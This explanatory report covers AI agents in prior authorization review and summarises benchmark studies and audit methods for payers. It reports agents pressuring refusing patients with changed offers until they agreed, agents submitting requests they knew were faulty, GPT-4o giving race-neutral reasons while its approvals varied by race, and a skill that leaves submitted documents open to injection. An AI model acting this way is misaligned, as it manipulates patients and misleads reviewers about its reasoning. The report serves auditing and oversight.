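Omissions may also change what people decide. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), people who read AI-generated versions of clinical cases recommended self-care more often, and referrals and tests less often, than they did with the original text. The AI may have left out or obscured relevant facts, making the patients seem less ill. The researchers also suggest that people may be worse than models at interpreting AI-written text, and they did not determine which explanation is right.

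A hospital can measure both kinds of error on its own records, but it has to count them differently. Suppose clinicians choose 50 records and, before seeing any summary, write down the ten most important facts in each. These figures are invented too:

| Error | What the clinicians check | Errors found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 1,000 statements in the summaries | 10 | 1% |
| Omission | 500 important facts in the records | 30 | 6% |

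Each summary contains 20 statements, so a 1 percent rate of invented facts can affect up to one summary in five if the ten invented facts are all in different summaries. The hospital should also record how serious each error is, since a wrong appointment date matters less than a missing allergy.

Asking for shorter summaries will usually reduce the number of invented facts but increase the number of omissions. A hospital that counts only invented facts could therefore record fewer errors while its summaries get worse.

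### Summaries for a coverage review

A payer's reviewer uses a summary to decide whether the patient meets specific criteria, and a single phrase can change the decision. If the policy requires a failed course of physical therapy, "referred to physical therapy" and "completed physical therapy" lead to different decisions, and a summary can easily replace one with the other.

Every fact in such a summary should therefore cite its source document, date and page. The reviewer can then take a few minutes to check the two or three facts that decide the case, without trusting the whole summary or rereading the whole packet. Anthropic tells healthcare customers that they can trace Claude's answers to the source, but in the prior authorization skill, the payer has to add a field for this.

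Page numbers don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no page. For that, the summary needs an entry for each criterion, including those for which Claude found nothing, and a list of the documents it searched. For the knee patient, it might look like this:

| Criterion | What the record shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Joint damage on X-ray | Severe narrowing of the joint space | X-ray report, 9 February, page 2 |
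| Failed course of physical therapy | None; the surgeon considers it unsafe after a stroke | Office note, 3 March, page 6 |
| Pain despite medication | Not found | Searched the office notes of 9 February and 3 March; the packet has no medication list |

The reviewer can see from the last row that the evidence may be in a document the clinic didn't send. If the summary recorded only that the patient had not tried medication, the payer might deny the request because of a missing page.

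Citing sources also keeps an error from spreading. A reviewer may copy a sentence from the summary into the decision letter, and the clinic may file that letter in the patient's record. Claude may later cite the letter, with a date and page number, as evidence of the invented 12 weeks of therapy. The payer can prevent this by having Claude cite only the original notes and test results, not letters or earlier summaries.

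## How well AI agents do this work in tests

When Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, it cited two tests, MedAgentBench and MedCalc, as evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 was "a major forward step". Anthropic gave the model a large allowance for reasoning and let it use Python for the calculations.

Stanford's MedAgentBench puts an agent in a simulated hospital record system. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes MedAgentBench's tasks as clinical, such as ordering lab tests and reviewing notes. MedCalc tests medical calculations, such as estimating kidney function from a blood test.

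A coverage reviewer sometimes needs to find a lab result or check a score, so these abilities help. But neither test includes a coverage policy. An agent could get a perfect score on both without deciding whether six weeks of home exercise count as a failed course of physical therapy, or noticing that a packet contains no therapy notes.

### A simulated clinic and insurer

CHI-Bench, which came out in May 2026, is much closer to the real work. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, simulated 20 healthcare apps and wrote 75 tasks, 25 in each of three areas:

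- In provider prior authorization, the agent gathers evidence from the chart and submits the request, or recognizes that the request isn't ready.
- In payer review, it checks the request against the policy, decides it and sends the letter.
- In care management, it phones a patient with a serious illness, asks whether the patient wants to join a support program, and writes a care plan.

In one payer task, a doctor has requested an overnight sleep study for a 52-year-old man who snores and is sleepy during the day. The policy has nine criteria. One requires a score of at least 10 on a sleepiness questionnaire, and the patient scored 14. The agent has to find the evidence for all nine, cite the policy for each and approve the study.

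The agent works without a human colleague. In a payer task, it may have to act first as the nurse who reviews the request and then as the physician who decides it, and it can't change a step after passing the case on. It has a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, software and medical policies. The handbook is an agent skill, like Anthropic's prior authorization skill, but far larger.

To grade the agent, software first checks the records it left, including the case's final status, the forms and the letters. Then a model, Claude Opus 4.7, judges whether the reasoning follows from the policy and the chart. The agent must pass both checks and gets no partial credit.

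Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with three tries at each task. The table shows the four with the highest overall scores.

| Model and software | Provider prior authorization | Payer review | Care management | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 24.0% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 26.2% |
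| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 24.0% | 17.3% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 20.9% |

The ranking is uncertain because there were only 75 tasks. The likely range for Opus 4.6 is about 20 to 37 percent, which includes the scores of the other three. Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.30 per try, compared with $6.47 for Opus 4.6, so a payer using Sonnet 4.6 would get nearly the same results for a fifth of the price.

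The tasks are hard but possible. A healthcare worker who had no part in building the test tried 15 of them and completed 13, including four of the five payer tasks. This is one person's result on a small sample, so it gives only a rough idea of how trained staff would perform.

An agent could also make the right decision and still fail a try, for example by correctly approving the sleep study but leaving out a citation or not sending the letter. The 41.3 percent for payer review is therefore the share of cases Opus 4.6 completed properly from start to finish, and it may have made the correct decision in a larger share.

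### Solving a case once or every time

The percentages above count single tries. If only tasks that an agent solved on all three tries are counted, Opus 4.6's overall score falls from 28.0 to 18.7 percent and GPT-5.5's from 20.9 to 9.3 percent.

In payer review, however, Opus 4.6 barely fell, from 41.3 to 40.0 percent. If it had had the same 41.3 percent chance on every try, it would have solved only about 7 percent of the tasks three times in a row. The published rates make it possible to work out what happened to the 25 payer tasks:

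| Model | Solved all three times | Solved once or twice | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 5 | 18 |

Opus 4.6 reliably solved ten of the 25 tasks and reliably failed fourteen. If a payer ran each case twice and compared the results to catch mistakes, both Opus 4.6 runs would usually pass or both would fail, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the work was right. The check would be more useful with Sonnet 4.6, because nine of the 25 cases would sometimes come out differently, and the payer could send those to a person.

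Consistency is still an advantage if the payer can tell in advance which cases the agent handles well, because it could give the agent those cases and keep the rest for staff. The type of service might help predict this. Across all 30 setups, agents passed 34.7 percent of tries on imaging requests but only 1.7 percent on specialty drugs. Each category contains just a few tasks, though, so a payer would need to test the agent on its own past cases, several times each, before using service type to assign work.

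### A queue of cases and a second agent

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all 25 tasks from one area in a single session. The average success rate fell to 3.8 percent, from 24.4 percent for Opus 4.7 and 20.9 percent for GPT-5.5 with one task per session. Because the models differ, the 3.8 percent isn't directly comparable with the 28.0 percent for Opus 4.6.

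The agents kept starting new cases without finishing the old ones. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. Neither agent submitted any prior authorization requests. Each passed an average of two of the 25 tasks, presumably ones where the right choice was not to submit. Claude used at most about 70 percent of its context, so it hadn't run out of space. A payer can avoid most of this problem by starting a new session for every request.

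The researchers also had a provider agent prepare a request and a payer agent review it, both using GPT-5.5. The success rate on 23 tasks was zero, compared with 30.4 percent when the provider agent worked alone on the same tasks.

That result looks worse than it is because a case passed only if both agents satisfied every check. Even if the two had worked as well together as they did separately, they would have passed only about one case in ten. The main cause of failure was that the payer agent never finished the physician's decision, which happened in 18 cases. The agents also held none of the five peer-to-peer reviews that were needed, but held two that weren't. If clinics and insurers both automate their side, some requests could stall without anyone noticing.

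### Why the agents failed

There were 5,886 failed tries, and Chen and colleagues had a model sort them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong clinical or procedural judgment | 35.4% |
| Left out a required step | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, went in circles or gave up | 15.6% |
| Misread the policy | 13.2% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 10.7% |
| Software fault outside the agent's control | 1.0% |
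| Invented a fact | 0.8% |

Invented facts were the rarest cause of failure. Much more often, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When agents misread a policy, they had read on average only 18.5 percent of the policy documents that the answer key relied on.

Some of the unfinished cases needed very little more work. In one, Grok 4.3 was preparing a request to repair a torn rotator cuff in the shoulder. It had collected all the evidence and written the letter, but saved the request form blank. The software reported 16 missing fields. Grok had the information for all of them, but recommended filling them in as a next step and stopped.

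In care management, 337 failures came from agents that kept changing their offer after a patient refused, until the patient agreed.

GPT-5.5's success rate in payer review fell from 32.0 to 17.3 percent when the researchers removed the part of the handbook that describes procedures. Removing the library of medical policies hardly changed the rate, which is surprising because the work is supposed to depend on those policies. In provider prior authorization, too many instructions may do harm, since the agent sometimes kept checking and then refused to submit. Worked examples didn't consistently help. A payer adapting Anthropic's skill would probably do better to improve the written procedure than to add examples.

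### Who built CHI-Bench and who graded it

Actava AI, a healthcare AI company, led the project with researchers from several universities. Clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine helped develop the handbook. A company in this field may benefit from showing that general-purpose agents fall short, and Actava titled its press release *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026). The 72 percent is the failure rate of the best setup, and the others failed more often.

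Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the test cases, played the patients and graded the results, which could favor other Claude models. To check for this, the researchers had GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, regrade three setups. Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 28.0 to 21.8 percent, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9 percent. Opus 4.6's lead therefore depends largely on the grader, although both graders put both models' success rates below a third.

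On 17 tasks, every setup failed every try. Nine of them involve preparing a new request, where the grading requires a specific set of documents. The 17 tasks could be very hard, or the answer key could be stricter than a real insurer. Practicing healthcare workers reviewed every task, which makes outright errors less likely but doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When the evidence is missing

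The default mode of Anthropic's prior authorization skill relies on Claude to notice when a packet lacks evidence and pend the request. In CHI-Bench, agents were especially bad at such cases. Across all 30 setups, they passed about 31 percent of attempts at payer tasks when the right outcome was an approval, 17 percent when it was a denial and 3 percent when it was a pend. Agents working for providers had the same difficulty, passing 38 percent of attempts when the request was ready to submit but only about 2 percent when it needed more documents or evidence.

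Only five payer tasks called for a pend, and an agent could fail one for reasons unrelated to the decision to pend. A Korean study, *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026), provides better evidence because it isolates that decision. It tested six models on the national insurer's rules for treating three gynecologic cancers. The researchers wrote three cases for each of 74 drug treatments: one patient who qualifies, one who doesn't, and one whose record lacks a fact that the rules require.

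The cases differ. For example, the insurer pays for topotecan, a cervical cancer drug, as a second treatment when the cancer has come back. The last column of the table includes all the treatments in the study.

| What the model knows about the patient | Right answer | Correct answers on all such cases |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer has come back, and this is the second treatment | Eligible | 93.2–98.6% |
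| The cancer has come back, and this is the first treatment | Ineligible | 86.5–97.3% |
| The cancer has come back | Cannot be determined | 44.6–70.3% |

The models' overall accuracy ranged from 77.9 to 88.7 percent, but as the last row shows, they usually assumed that a missing fact was favorable. Of the 74 cases with a missing fact, Claude Opus 4.6 got 42 right but called 31 patients eligible and one ineligible. Guesses of this kind caused 196 of the six models' 235 errors.

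The prior authorization skill would make the same mistake if it marked a criterion MET when it should be INSUFFICIENT, which could turn a pend into an approval. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, 250 lacked evidence. If the skill made this mistake as often as Opus 4.6 did in the Korean study, it would recommend approving about 105 of those 250.

Mistaken approvals could go unnoticed for a long time, because patients would rarely complain about them and most state laws on AI restrict only refusals. The payer would pay for care that may not meet its policy. A clinic that uses Claude to prepare requests risks a denial instead, because it will send an incomplete packet if Claude assumes that a missing fact is present.

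Seo and colleagues tried to fix the errors with a prompt that told the models to verify every condition step by step, but it made no significant difference. When they converted the PDF guidelines to plain structured text, the accuracy of the two Claude models fell by more than 10 points. A payer that adds its own policies to the skill should therefore test Claude on both the original PDF and a text version before choosing one.

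The cases were short lists of facts, which would be harder to find in a real chart. But the researchers treated every missing fact as decisive, while a clinician might reasonably infer some of them. The models tested are no longer current. The researchers work at ETOILE, a Korean company, and at universities and hospitals in Seoul. They built the test themselves, and a nurse who reviews insurance claims checked the answers. The researchers did not measure how well people would do on the same cases.

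### Filling in payers' websites

CHI-Bench agents use connectors, but much of this work takes place on websites without them. HealthAdminBench tests whether an agent can do the work on such sites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. After watching hospital staff work for more than 100 hours, Bedi and colleagues built copies of a hospital record system, two payer websites and a fax service. The test has 135 tasks: 60 on prior authorization, 60 on denials and appeals, and 15 on orders for medical equipment.

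| Agent | Prior authorization | Denials and appeals | Equipment orders | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use tool | 38.3% | 25.0% | 73.3% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer-use tool | 26.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the researchers' own software | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 14.8% |

The same Claude model scored more than twice as high with Anthropic's tool as with the researchers' software, so a score measures the whole setup, not just the model.

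GPT-5.4 got 82.8 percent of the individual steps right but finished about a quarter of the tasks. A task has between 12 and 13 checked steps on average, and one mistake fails the task. If mistakes were independent, an agent would need to get about 99.2 percent of steps right to complete nine tasks in ten. So an impressive demonstration of one step, such as finding a diagnosis code, is weak evidence that an agent can file an appeal.

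Both agents succeeded about 96 percent of the time at finding information. They did much worse on steps that required clinical reasoning, where Claude succeeded 61 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 77 percent. The researchers reviewed Claude's failures and found that it often avoided downloading and uploading files, forgot details it had seen earlier, and rarely went back to look for something it had missed.

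Real payer websites would be harder in some respects. The copies had no login codes or session timeouts, and they never changed their layout.

The researchers, who come from Stanford, its hospital system and a company called Kinetic Systems, also trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on 100 of the tasks. Training raised its success rate on the other 35 from about 17 percent to 40 percent, which was better than Claude Opus 4.6 did under the same conditions. However, 35 tasks is a small sample, and Kinetic has an interest in this finding because the trained model carries the company's name.

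Anthropic later ran HealthAdminBench on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* explains that Anthropic used its own version of the test, gave the models a skill file for each website, ran each task once and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the results. Anthropic warns against comparing its score directly with the published ones. In June 2026, Steel.dev had results only from Anthropic and the test's creators.

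### Turning a policy into rules

Alternatively, a language model can write the rules and ordinary software can apply them. Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal tried this at Portland State University and UnitedHealth's Optum in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026). They used no patient records and asked only whether a health plan covers a procedure code, which is a simpler question than whether a particular patient needs the procedure.

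The method has four steps:

1. A search model finds the passages in the plan document that decide whether the plan covers the code. About 20 coding experts had labelled its training data.
2. GPT-4.1 describes each procedure by a set of true-or-false facts, such as whether it is surgery.
3. GPT-4.1 turns each passage into if-then rules that use those facts.
4. Ordinary software applies the rules and reports which one decided the case.

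On 814 codes and seven plans, the rules gave the right answer 87 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 82 percent of the time when given each whole plan document, and 92 percent when given only the passages the search model had found. Two other OpenAI models got 94 percent with those passages. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right passage, and writing rules after that lowers accuracy somewhat.

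Pokharel and colleagues argue that the rules are worth this loss because they are much cheaper to apply, at $22 for 11,000 codes compared with $4,840 or more for a language model. The language model figure looks too high. It is 44 cents per code, but at the prices listed in the paper, the cheapest model could read the retrieved passages for well under a cent.

The better argument for rules is that a person can inspect them. In about three-quarters of the errors, GPT-4.1 had left a relevant fact out of a rule. Staff who find such a rule can correct it for all later requests, while a language model may repeat a mistake in a new case. Rules could suit the fixed parts of a review, such as whether a plan excludes a service, but they would help less with a surgeon's explanation of why a patient couldn't have physical therapy.

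### Newer models and Anthropic's own skill

The models in these tests are several generations behind the current ones. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, published in September 2026, Johnson and Naimi ran some newer models on CHI-Bench and tested two kinds of extra instructions. One was a general procedure for working carefully. The other was a checklist of what the finished work should contain, written for each case from its own policy and published standards.

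| Model and instructions | Provider prior authorization | Payer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extra instructions | 24% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general procedure | 40% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, checklist for each case | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, checklist for each case | 72% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no extra instructions | 28% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general procedure | 28% | 32% |

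The checklist made a much bigger difference than the move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Across all three areas, Opus 5 solved 54.7 percent of the tasks, about twice the best score in the original study. But Johnson and Naimi developed their checklists while working with the public tasks, so the gain may be smaller on cases they hadn't seen. They were also testing their own framework. Each area has only 25 tasks, so a single task changes that area's score by four percentage points.

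Without extra instructions, newer models did not always do better. Claude Fable 5 solved 20 percent of the provider tasks, and Opus 4.8 solved 8 percent of the payer tasks, far below the 41.3 percent that Chen and colleagues reported for Opus 4.6. Differences in how the two teams ran the test may explain part of that gap. Either way, a payer shouldn't assume that a new model will improve its results without testing it first.

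Neither study includes Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, though Actava keeps a live leaderboard that may add newer entries. The nearest evidence for current models comes from HANDBOOK.md, which tests whether agents follow long company policies in five kinds of business. The results page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists HANDBOOK.md scores of 52.3 percent for Opus 5.5, 47.1 percent for Fable 5.1 and 36.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Following a long policy is a large part of coverage review, but the HANDBOOK.md tasks aren't about medical necessity.

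None of these studies tested Anthropic's prior authorization skill, and the launch announcement gives no accuracy figure for it. CHI-Bench's payer tasks are the closest match, since the best setup ran Claude with an agent skill. But in CHI-Bench the agent must finish the whole case alone, while the prior authorization skill pauses for a reviewer. The reviewer would easily notice a missing letter, but would find it much harder to spot an approval that rests on a fact missing from the packet, because every criterion would appear as MET.

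## Checking the tools' output

Every safeguard described so far relies on a person to confirm Claude's work. The prior authorization skill requires a reviewer to accept its recommendation, and the law often requires a clinician to make or approve a denial. How much this protects patients and payers depends on how often that person notices mistakes, which each organization has to measure for itself. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* reports that many insurers neither document the accuracy of their models nor test them for bias.

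### When people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it produces, commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a biopsy because Claude wrongly marked a criterion as MET, and an error of omission by overlooking an exclusion in the policy because Claude never mentioned it.

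*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured errors of commission among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone, then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting mistakes larger.

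More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they have checked the AI's output. The 7 percent figure doesn't apply to coverage review, because it depends on the task and on how often the AI is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. Few real tools would be wrong that often, but a payer that starts Claude on easy requests would put its reviewers through much the same sequence.

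People also defer more to advice that is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. They seem to work best when checking the AI's output is much easier than doing the task alone. In its audit document, Claude gives a fluent reason for each criterion, which may persuade a reviewer even if the reason is wrong. A page reference for each fact would help the reviewer more.

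### Agents that submit faulty requests

An agent that fills in requests for a clinic may also fail to stop when it should. Stanford Medicine's *The 1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) gives an example from HealthAdminBench. An order requires a face-to-face evaluation, but the one in the chart is more than six months old, which makes the order invalid. Many agents can read the date but carry on anyway, and some try to fax the incomplete paperwork.

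*Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests for exome and genome sequencing, which doctors use to diagnose rare diseases. The researchers built a copy of a payer's website and 836 synthetic patient records, some with faults that should have stopped the request. Gemini 3 Pro completed 95 percent of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94 percent, but they almost never withheld a faulty request. Gemini 3 Flash withheld 17 percent of the faulty requests but completed only 56 percent of its tasks.

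Gemini 3 Pro identified 91 percent of the problems when the researchers gave it the faulty records without the website, but it didn't act on them while filling in a form.

Nie and colleagues call this automation bias, but they measured the agent's tendency to submit. They tested models, not people, so their results don't show whether a human reviewer would have stopped the same requests.

A clinic could have a model check each record in a separate step before an agent opens the payer's website. However, the 91 percent figure covers only faulty records, so it doesn't show whether the model would also reject sound ones, which would make it of little use as a checker.

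This happened in a follow-up from the same laboratory, *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026), which expanded the test to 23 kinds of fault, such as a sample collection date before the patient's birth, or sequencing that the patient had already had. Of the 180 test cases, 141 were faulty and 39 were sound. Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped for the right reason on 64 percent of the faulty cases, but it also withheld 38 of the 39 sound ones.

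Arora and Liu suggest that vendors may have changed their models since the earlier study without announcing it. But Arora and Liu also used a different Gemini model and harder faults, which seem at least as likely to explain the reversal.

They then had Claude Opus 4.8 adapt the agent by changing its instructions, its underlying model and the software around it. They repeated the whole process three times with the same 20 training cases:

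| Agent | Faulty cases stopped for the right reason | Sound cases submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, before adaptation | 64% | 1 of 39 |
| First adapted agent | 65% | 18 of 39 |
| Second adapted agent | 75% | 37 of 39 |
| Third adapted agent | 40% | 2 of 39 |

Even the best of these agents filled in only 10 of the 39 forms perfectly. A clinic therefore has to test the exact setup it plans to use, with both faulty and sound requests. It should look at individual cases as well as the overall score. When Arora and Liu ran the same adapted agent three times, its overall score barely changed, but about 20 of the 180 cases switched between success and failure.

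### Race, age and substance use

In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's coverage decisions depend on who the patient is. They asked GPT-4o to act as an insurer's medical reviewer with limited resources. Each patient had the same tongue cancer and needed reconstruction after surgery. The model had to choose between a free flap, which rebuilds the tongue with tissue from the forearm, and a skin graft, which is cheaper and simpler.

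The researchers varied the patient's age, sex, race, income, zip code and substance use, and ran each profile 100 times, for a total of 19,900 runs.

| Patient | Runs in which GPT-4o approved the flap |
|---|---|
| Asian man, 30 | 73% |
| White man, 30 | 60% |
| Black man, 30 | 30% |
| White man, 60 | 49% |
| Black man, 60 | 44% |
| No substance use, 55 | 43% |
| Smoker, 55 | 18% |
| Heavy drinker, 55 | 16% |

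With 100 runs per profile, the 30-point gap between young white and Black men is far too large to be due to chance. The 5-point gap at age 60 could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o favored richer patients, but their detailed results are mixed. On average, it approved the flap in 44 percent of runs for five high-income zip codes and 36 percent for five low-income ones, but the highest rate of the ten, 64 percent, was for a low-income part of Los Angeles. When the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status directly, the poorer patient did better in three of the four racial groups.

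When the profiles gave only age, sex and race, GPT-4o never mentioned race or sex in its reasons. A reviewer who read these reasons one at a time would have found mostly ordinary arguments, such as faster recovery or better function, and no sign of a racial pattern. In the runs that combined race with socioeconomic status, GPT-4o sometimes wrote that neither was relevant to the decision, even though its approval rates differed.

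The researchers then added details about the tumor and a statement that the flap should give better function. With these additions, GPT-4o approved the flap in 98 to 100 percent of runs for every combination of age, sex, race and socioeconomic status. Approval still varied with substance use, from 100 percent for patients who used none to 90 percent for smokers, 77 percent for drinkers and 60 percent for people who used illicit drugs. The added text nearly gave away the answer, so the experiment can't show whether the tumor details alone would have closed the gaps.

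GPT-4o is an old model, and the patients were invented, with cases designed so that either operation was a reasonable choice. Claude usually has written criteria to apply, which leaves less room for this kind of bias. The risk is greater when Claude finds no policy and does a general review, or when a criterion is as vague as "appropriate for the patient".

### Changing only the patient's details

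An insurer can run a similar test on its own requests. The numbers here are an invented example.

1. Choose 200 past requests, with plenty of borderline ones, since clear cases may hide a bias.
2. Make two versions of each packet that differ in one detail, such as whether the notes describe the patient as Black or white. Change it everywhere it appears, or Claude may react to the contradiction instead.
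3. Leave alone any detail that the policy uses. Age and sex legitimately affect the criteria for some services.
4. Run each version in a new session, with the same policy and instructions.
5. Count the pairs in which Claude's recommendation changed, and in which direction.

Suppose the recommendation changes in 20 of the 200 pairs. Some changes will be random, but these should favor each group about equally. A split of 12 favoring white patients and 8 favoring Black patients is well within chance. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time, so the insurer should look for the cause. It should also compare the marks for each criterion, because a bias may appear there before it changes a recommendation.

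This test needs far fewer cases than a comparison of real patients. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared their company's product with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real requests. They looked at error rates rather than approval rates, because approval rates can differ between groups for sound medical reasons. The product disagreed with the nurses on about 6 percent of cases, and this rate varied by less than a percentage point by sex, age and socioeconomic status. For race, only 920 cases had usable data, and the result was inconclusive.

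Selvaraj and colleagues treated a gap of up to 5 percentage points as acceptable. That is generous when the usual error rate is 6 percent, because a group with an 11 percent error rate would still be within the limit. They also combined wrong approvals with unnecessary referrals to a person, although only the referrals delay care.

The paired test examines only Claude, not the reviewer, so a payer still needs to compare final decisions and waiting times across groups of real patients.

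### Checks for everyday use

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer relies on it less, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The payer's software could show the reviewer each criterion and the relevant pages, record the reviewer's marks, and only then show Claude's. The reviewer also needs access to the whole packet, because Claude may have chosen the wrong pages. Doing this for every request would use up much of the time that Claude saves, so a payer might do it for one in ten requests, chosen at random.

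Patients rarely complain about wrong approvals, so the payer should check approvals as well as denials. It should have someone review a random sample of approvals without seeing Claude's answer or the first reviewer's decision.

Suppose the auditor checks 150 random approvals and finds none wrong. If the true error rate were 2 percent, each approval would have a 98 percent chance of being right, and the chance that all 150 were right would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5 percent. The payer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 2 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, so showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 cases without an error.

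One wrong approval among the 150 raises the limit to about 3 percent. The calculation also assumes the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches 80 percent of them, finding none in the sample shows only that the rate is below about 2.5 percent.

Serious problems show up much sooner. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, Claude would wrongly approve about 105 if it treated missing facts the way Opus 4.6 did in the Korean study. Those would make up 15 percent of its 705 approvals, and a random sample of 20 approvals would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one wrong one.

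Denials and pends need their own samples. For each pend, the auditor should check whether the missing document was in the packet all along.

**Planted errors.** An audit measures how many errors get through, but not whether reviewers are catching any. The payer can test reviewers by taking an old request with a known answer, removing the physical therapy notes, leaving Claude's mark as MET and putting the case in a reviewer's queue. Some planted cases should contain the opposite mistake, a pend for a patient who qualifies. The software has to stop any letter from going out for a planted case.

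Biro and colleagues used this method in 2025 to test doctors who answer patient messages. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately.

If a payer's reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, its best estimate of their catch rate is 70 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 88 percent. Combining several months of results would narrow that range. Submitted documents can also sway a model, and the outside audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub found that the skill doesn't mark them as untrusted input.

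A low override rate could mean that Claude is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. The planted errors help distinguish the two by showing what share of mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose Claude is wrong on 50 of 1,000 requests and reviewers catch 70 percent of its mistakes. They should override about 35 recommendations. A reviewer who handles similar cases but overrides only 2 per 1,000 probably isn't reading the packets. The payer should count overrides separately by reviewer, by service, and by whether Claude recommended approving or pending the request, since reviewers may correct wrong pends but overlook wrong approvals.

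### Guidance from the Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI (2025), published guidance on AI in prior authorization in December 2025. It covers tools that match a patient's records to a payer's criteria. CHAI says that payers cannot use these tools to deny requests automatically, and that people should set the rules for what happens after the matching. In Anthropic's skill, Claude does both steps, marking the criteria and then recommending a decision.

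CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends these checks, among others:

- The tool should correctly represent at least 90 percent of the policy criteria that don't call for judgment.
- Before launch, the organization should rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The three scores multiplied together should come to less than 100.
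- When the tool finds that a request meets the criteria, it should be right about equally often for each demographic group. A gap of more than 5 percentage points should lead to a review.
- The share of claims that the payer pays only after a successful appeal should not rise after the tool's launch.
- Developers should test the tool again after a policy changes.

These checks are useful starting points, but some would miss important problems. A failure that scores 10 for severity, the maximum, and 3 each for frequency and detection would pass, because the scores multiply to 90. The demographic check covers only requests that the tool says meet the criteria, so its figure might not change if Claude wrongly pended more requests for Black patients who qualified. The payer should also compare how often the tool pends requests for qualified patients in each group. Tracking successful appeals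 doesn't catch wrong approvals or errors in the many denials that nobody appeals.

The organizations that led the work have a stake in these rules. CHAI's *AI-Supported Prior Authorization Criteria Matching* lists 14 leaders, including three from UnitedHealth Group, two from CVS Health, and others from companies that sell prior authorization software. Mayo Clinic, Stanford and several other health systems were members, but the list includes no patient organization.

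### What the checks cost

These estimates assume that a review without Claude takes 30 minutes, the low end of Anthropic's range, and that staff need 15 minutes to prepare each test packet.

| Check | Amount | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the recommendation | 1 in 10 requests | Up to 50 hours per 1,000 requests |
| Audit of approvals | 150 cases | 75 hours |
| Audit of denials and pends | 150 of each | 150 hours |
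| Planted errors | 20 cases | 5 hours to prepare, plus the reviewers' time |
| Override rates | All requests | Very little once the software records them |
| Changed patient details | 200 pairs | 50 hours, plus 400 model runs |

The model runs are cheap by comparison. Arora and Liu paid about 94 cents per case for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so 400 runs at that price would cost less than $400. Claude's price would depend on the model and the length of the packet.

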